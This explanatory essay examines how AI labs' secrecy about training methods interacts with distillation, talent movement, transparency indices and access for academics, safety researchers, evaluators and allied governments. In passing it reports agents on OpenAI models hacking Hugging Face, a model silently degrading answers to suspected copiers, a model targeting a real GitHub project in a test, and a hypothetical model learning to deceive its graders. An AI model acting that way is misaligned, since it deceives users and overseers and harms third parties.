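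Staff also carry methods between firms. They may describe them to friends or use them in a new job without copying any files, which is much harder to detect than the insider thefts that prosecutors have pursued. Epoch points out that people move in both directions, from OpenAI to smaller companies such as the French developer Mistral and from universities to the largest labs. The best-funded labs may well gain more than they lose. Epoch estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

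Outsiders can also infer a method from a product or demonstration. In late 2020 DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict protein shapes far better than earlier programs. The company described the general design but not the exact architecture or training techniques. Within seven months a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, and the two groups published their papers on the same day in July 2021.

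On one measure of accuracy, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%, although the academics had probably used only half as much computation. DeepMind kept some advantage by withholding the details, but an outline was enough for capable outsiders to reproduce most of its performance. They also knew that a solution existed. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first had done it.

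Reasoning models may have spread between the American labs even faster. Epoch repeats a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the technique behind o1 about two weeks after OpenAI announced the model. If so, withholding the method did almost nothing to slow a well-equipped competitor, though Anthropic may already have been working on something similar.

### Distillation

A company can also copy some of a model's abilities, and may get many of the benefits of its training methods, without learning what those methods are. In distillation, the company sends the model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This requires only customer access, so withholding papers offers no protection against it.

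In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Epoch estimates that MiniMax alone might have collected 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange. By comparison, DeepSeek used only about four billion tokens to distil R1's skills into smaller models.

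On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory about six Chinese companies. The agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, along with the three companies Anthropic had accused. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the six had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, across millions of interactions, since at least late 2024.

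Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) quotes the agencies calling the campaigns "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker charge than directing them, and the advisory's title accuses companies rather than the state. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reports that the agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique. AI companies routinely use it on their own models, as Meta did for Muse Glimmer, so the dispute is about distilling another company's models without permission. China rejected the accusations.

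The advisory also described distillation as the "critical core" of the companies' model development, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Five months earlier, Epoch had made a more modest estimate: distillation might cut the computation a company needs several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage but not remove it. A company that wants a model with broad reasoning skills probably still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning. The agencies may have evidence that Epoch lacked, but Epoch had no stake in how large the threat looked, and it admitted that its evidence was patchy.

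In DeepSeek's own experiments, distillation seemed to transfer narrow skills much better than broad knowledge. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models, of different sizes, on R1's answers. The largest, which has nearly as many parameters (learned numbers) in use at a time as R1, scored 94% on a set of mathematics problems where R1 scored 97%, and 62% on difficult science questions where R1 scored 72%. The smallest, with about a twenty-fifth as many as R1, scored 84% on the mathematics but only 34% on the science. A distilled model may therefore look closer to the frontier on popular tests than it is in general use.

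To prevent distillation, labs can try to detect suspicious accounts, hide their models' reasoning, or limit their best models to chosen customers. Limiting access would be the most effective, but it would reduce sales. The American government promised in spring 2026 to help stop distillation, but Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that its plan would worry Chinese labs much. If a lab's rivals can buy access to its products, whom it sells to may matter more than whether it publishes a training method.

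### What a delay of months is worth

A lag of four to eight months could cover nearly all the time that a minor training trick stays useful. It covers only the beginning of that period for a lasting change such as reasoning training, which labs continued to use and improve after DeepSeek's paper.

The value of each month also depends on the pace of progress. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that Kimi K3 was about six months behind the closed frontier, which was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". A rough calculation shows how a shorter lag can be a larger disadvantage. If the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months, a rival ten months behind needs about 2.4 times as much as the lab. If it halves every four months, a rival six months behind needs about 2.8 times as much.

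Nearly all the measured lags are longer than the one or two months that Aschenbrenner thought too short for safety, but shorter than the one or two years he hoped for. They are averages taken while labs were still competing, so a lab keeps its lead of a few months only by continuing to find things its rivals don't have.

UK AISI describes the lag in hacking skills as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before similar skills become available in models without safeguards. A delay of months is useful, since software companies can fix a lot in half a year. But most of that benefit comes from controlling access to the models. Withholding a paper adds to it only if the paper would have helped developers of open models catch up sooner.

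In November 2026 Joshua Achiam, a long-time OpenAI researcher, argued that secrecy becomes a weaker defence once AI can rediscover unpublished results. A lab's secret would then last only until a rival's AI found it, without help from a spy or a departing employee. If he is right, every lab's secrets should last for less time, and labs will benefit less from withholding papers each year.

There is some evidence that AI can already work backwards from small clues. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. The fixes showed the model where to look for the weaknesses. A lab that announces a new capability, or accidentally leaves a hint in a paper on another subject, might give a rival's AI a similar starting point.

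Rediscovering a training method is harder for an AI than finding a browser attack, because its guesses are harder to test. A proposed browser attack can be tested within minutes, but a training method that looks good in a small experiment may fail in a large one. Epoch notes that AI companies spend most of their computing budget on experiments, so a state with few chips would gain less from an AI that does research than China would. Achiam's argument therefore counts most against secrecy aimed at the strongest rival.

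A rival's AI is also likely to be some months behind the lab's. The lab can use its better models to find new methods while the rival's models rediscover old ones, and Epoch thinks this could widen the capability gap even if the chip gap stays the same. Each secret would then lose its value sooner, but a rival that got each one a few months late might fall further behind.

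## Who loses access when labs stop publishing

The critics' comparison depends on both how soon rivals obtain an unpublished method and how much friendly readers would have gained from its publication (F in the earlier formula). The critics usually name academics, safety researchers and allied countries as the losers.

All three groups have complained in recent years, though not always about the same thing. Outsiders sometimes lose papers, lose the use of a model because a company or government has decided who may log in, or get access from a lab that limits what they can tell others. Only the loss of papers follows directly from withholding publication. If every lab published its training methods, a British tester without a login would still lack one, and evaluators would still be bound by the confidentiality clauses in their contracts.

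### How much less the labs disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by mostly American university researchers, is the most systematic measurement of what AI companies disclose. It scores 13 companies on whether they disclose each of 100 pieces of information. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, and 36 concern how people use it and how the company responds. The rest cover the model itself and its release. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025.

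The 17-point drop is hard to interpret because the team rewrote many indicators, set a higher standard for several, and got less cooperation from companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team's own summary, reports that 74% of the companies it contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report on themselves, but only 30% did in 2025. The team had to gather the information itself for six of the 13 companies, and companies that write their own reports score considerably higher. Part of the drop probably reflects fewer companies agreeing to report on themselves.

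Some of the losses are real, though. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, reported in 2024 that it had used about 6 × 10²³ calculations to train its model, and also reported energy and carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these figures. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost six or fewer. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on basic facts about their models, such as size and architecture, which academics want and a rival could use.

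The index is nonetheless a poor measure of whether labs publish their methods. DeepSeek released a paper explaining how it trained R1, yet the company scored 32, well below the average, while IBM scored 95. Many indicators cover information that wouldn't help anyone train a competing model, such as whether the company has a policy to protect whistleblowers, so companies can't plausibly cite foreign spies as a reason to withhold it.

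Other counts also show disclosure declining. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that, among models anyone can download, those with disclosed training data fell from over 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025, so disclosure declined even where developers released the weights. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) finds that the share of new models with published training times, hardware and sizes peaked in 2020, about three years before Google began to hold papers back. Many newer models come from small organizations that may not bother to document them, so deliberate secrecy may not explain the whole decline. Secrecy is a more likely explanation for the most capable systems, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes as also the least transparent.

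### What academics lose

Google DeepMind is the best documented case of a lab delaying its papers. In spring 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with seven current and former scientists, that the company had tightened its vetting, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that researchers needed several approvals and that the company held certain papers for six months. According to *Shifting Tides*, a blog post on joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year and that researchers learned early in the new process which work they could publish.

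Both accounts can be true, because a lab can publish hundreds of papers while holding back the few that matter most for its products. One researcher thought DeepMind would be unlikely to release something like the original transformer paper today.

Open models have recently taken about six months to match closed ones. If a lab delays a paper by six months, an academic might therefore read about a method at roughly the time competitors reach similar results on their own. That is a modest loss if the paper eventually appears, but a larger one for a doctoral student, who may have three or four years to finish a thesis.

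DeepMind reportedly held back some research that would have been little use to a spy. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said this included results showing Google's models performing worse and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Customers and safety researchers would have wanted to know about both. The accounts come from unnamed staff, but they fit a commercial motive better than a worry about foreign intelligence.

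Counts of conference papers don't settle how far companies have withdrawn from publishing. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) puts the industry-funded share of papers at top AI conferences at 0.6% in 1998 and 9% in 2022, with a decline after 2020. The detailed figures end in 2022, just before the labs became much more secretive. The decline may also mean companies moved to cheaper and quicker outlets, in which case their findings were still public.

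Evidence of harm to university research is mostly testimony. *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes Josh Albrecht, the technology chief of the start-up Imbue, as saying that the lack of openness had "put a damper on academic investigations". Albrecht also pointed out that the most successful AI companies were building on work done at Google or in universities. Nobody appears to have measured what academics would have achieved with the missing papers. Total AI publications have kept growing, but this is weak evidence that academics were unharmed, since researchers who can't study frontier methods will write about something else.

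A shortage of computing power also limits what academics can do with published research. Daniel Zhang of Stanford's AI institute told Albergotti that one of the most common complaints from researchers there was not having enough computing power for a doctoral thesis. Those researchers could not run a frontier training recipe at full scale, but a paper would still help them test the idea in small models. DeepSeek published its recipe for reasoning models four months after OpenAI previewed o1, and academics then tested the idea this way.

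That episode is the critics' clearest example of how much a paper helps outsiders, though the delay in this case was only a few months. American academics got the method from a Chinese company, but they have never learned exactly how OpenAI trained o1. If Chinese companies stopped publishing too, universities everywhere would lose much more from American labs' secrecy.

Albergotti gives an older example of what can be lost when companies keep research to themselves. IBM conceived a simplified type of computer processor in 1975 but set it aside because it had no business use. Five years later, researchers at Berkeley learned of it and spent years developing it with government money. Nearly every smartphone now contains a processor of that type. An AI lab probably drops many ideas that don't suit its products, but publishing them could help rivals avoid paying for experiments that failed.

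### What safety researchers lose

Labs still publish a good deal about safety. Anthropic told Albergotti that it was committed to publishing all its safety research and withheld only findings about capabilities, for competitive reasons. Companies also publish safety reports on many of their models, usually called system cards or model cards. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to disclose tests of their models' capabilities and risks.

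Leading AI companies are studying a narrower range of problems. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five leading companies and six universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on work done before release, such as shaping and testing a model's behaviour, and paid less attention to problems that appear in use. Outsiders would struggle to fill that gap because the companies hold the records of use. Wan and colleagues found that these records are among the things companies are least willing to describe.

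Wan and colleagues found that companies often published too little detail about their tests for anyone else to repeat them, and that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the questions may look safer or more capable than it is. Outsiders can't rule this out without knowing something about the training data, which labs treat as a secret, so in this case withholding technical detail directly weakens safety research.

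Fear of espionage is a weaker reason for publishing safety reports late, with little detail or not at all, because a company can describe how it tested a model for dangerous skills without explaining how it trained the model. In August 2025 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over its late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Critics also said that Google's first document for that model and Meta's for Llama 4 had too little detail. OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model.

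Safety researchers have complained just as strongly about access to models. In March 2024, more than 200 researchers asked AI companies in an open letter for a "safe harbor", a promise not to ban or sue people who test models in good faith. According to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*, they argued that broad rules against misuse left testers afraid of losing their accounts. A lab could have granted this request without publishing its methods.

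Measures against copying can also hinder testers. Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* recounts that Anthropic apologized in June 2026 after it emerged that its Fable 5 model had been silently limiting its answers to users suspected of trying to replicate its technology. An honest researcher who sent the model thousands of questions might have looked much like someone distilling it, and would not have known that the answers were worse than usual. This problem comes from defending a product against distillation and would remain if the company published its papers.

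### What outside evaluators may report

The sharpest dispute concerns embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company to examine its models and practices. In September 2026 Amodei said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that as late as 5 October they still wanted strict editorial control.

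According to those sources, the companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rival labs. The precautions under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. These measures are meant to stop evaluators from leaking. Controlling the published text limits only what readers can learn from it, so it would not stop an evaluator from selling a secret privately.

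Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

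These replies only partly resolve the disagreement. A right to approve a new firm's reports is editorial control, even if the company means to relax it later. Anthropic had just named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, and was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that talks between Anthropic and some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October, so the position may have changed.

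Evaluators had already set out their minimum conditions in a public letter, asking for independent control of their findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI.

Even if everyone acts in good faith, the evidence of a risk can also be a lab's trade secret. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model has learned to deceive the people grading it because of how its developer rewarded it during training. To show that the danger is real and that other labs might face it, the evaluator has to describe the reward, which competitors would also like to know about. If the lab removes that description, the public learns that a problem exists but can't judge the explanation.

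METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, went to OpenAI to examine an incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had planned to spend two days there, but the work took six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI then redacted non-public information from their report.

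METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also admitted that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting evaluators in had influenced their drafting and redactions. So a company's power over future access can soften a report even if the company edits nothing. Publishing more papers would not change that, because evaluators would still need the company's permission to enter.

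### Allied governments and foreign users

Decisions by the American government did the most to shut out allies in 2026. On 13 June it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two newest models, on national security grounds. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The restrictions ended by 30 June, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026). The government cleared Fable 5 for wider release, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a limited group of approved American organizations.

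In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it, according to Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said Washington wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners.

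Anthropic appears to have gone along with this. It did not give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which it described as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". By that description, organizations in all foreign countries were excluded, not only those in Britain. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had twice within a month declined to submit a model for testing. UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic said it was working with the American government to widen access to international partners as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

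On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the request, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment.

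Critics of secrecy can use these cases to show how quickly a friendly government can lose access, but neither case involved a decision about publication. UK AISI's testers learn what a model can do, but little about how the company trained it. Even if Anthropic had published every training method behind Mythos 5.1, the institute would still have had no model to test.

Allied countries lose something when labs withhold papers, though the public evidence is thin. A French company or a Canadian university loses the same paper as an American university, and may have fewer chances to hear about the method informally because most frontier labs are in the United States. Britain is partly an exception, since Google DeepMind is based in London. Like American academics, allied researchers can turn to the methods that Chinese companies publish, even though supporters of withholding justify it by rivalry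 with China.

### Sharing with chosen outsiders

Defenders of secrecy can answer that labs can share research with outsiders they trust without publishing it. Labs already share their models this way and, to a lesser extent, their internal records.

Labs can share models or research with selected outsiders without publishing them. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing in April 2026 because its Claude Mythos Preview model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave selected technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure access to the model so that they could fix their software first. The AI Security Institute also announces a research agreement with Google DeepMind on its website.

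| Arrangement | Who got in | What they received | Who was left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Selected technology companies and infrastructure operators | Use of a restricted model | The public, including most academics |
| UK AISI's tests before release | Government testers | Use of new models, including GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI itself, in the case of Mythos 5.1 |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Two safety nonprofits | Transcripts and six days on site | Readers of the report, for the redacted parts |
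| Embedded evaluation at Anthropic | Faculty, to begin with | Still under discussion in October 2026 | Evaluators that Anthropic did not choose |

These arrangements show that selective sharing is workable for models and records, but none of them clearly involved handing over a training method. Sharing methods would be riskier, because a visitor can remember a method and take it home. Sharing models selectively also carries risk, and Homeland Security Newswire names unauthorized access to restricted models as one of the reported reasons for the June crackdown.

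In the earlier model, which gives only rough estimates, the tightest lab has 50 readers, one copy and a 30% chance of losing a method to a given state within a year. Adding ten vetted outsiders who were as discreet as the staff would raise that chance to about 33%. If their institute also kept its own copy, guarded no better than the lab's, the chance would be about 40%. A lab can therefore avoid most of the extra risk by having outsiders read the material on its premises. In the loosest lab, with 1,000 readers and 15 copies, the chance is already 99.9% and ten more readers would barely change it, so spying is a weak reason for such a lab to keep vetted safety researchers out.

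Vetting can fail, as it did when American officials accepted Britain's assurance about Klaus Fuchs. A cautious lab would want to check an ally's nominees itself, but many university researchers and small nonprofits might not have the time or money for a long screening process.

The labs also decide whom to trust, which is a bigger problem for outsiders than the screening itself. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing organization Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A researcher who expects to write a hostile report is less likely to be invited than one with a friendly record. Both can read a published paper without the lab's permission.

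Governments could instead choose who reads the labs' research, but outsiders would then depend on what the government passes on. The American centre that tests AI models, known until recently as CAISI, has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It has no permanent leader, and its annual budget of $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why it had stopped releasing reports on the safety of AI systems. If the labs shared their methods only with that centre, the government might be better informed, but academics would learn no more than they do now.
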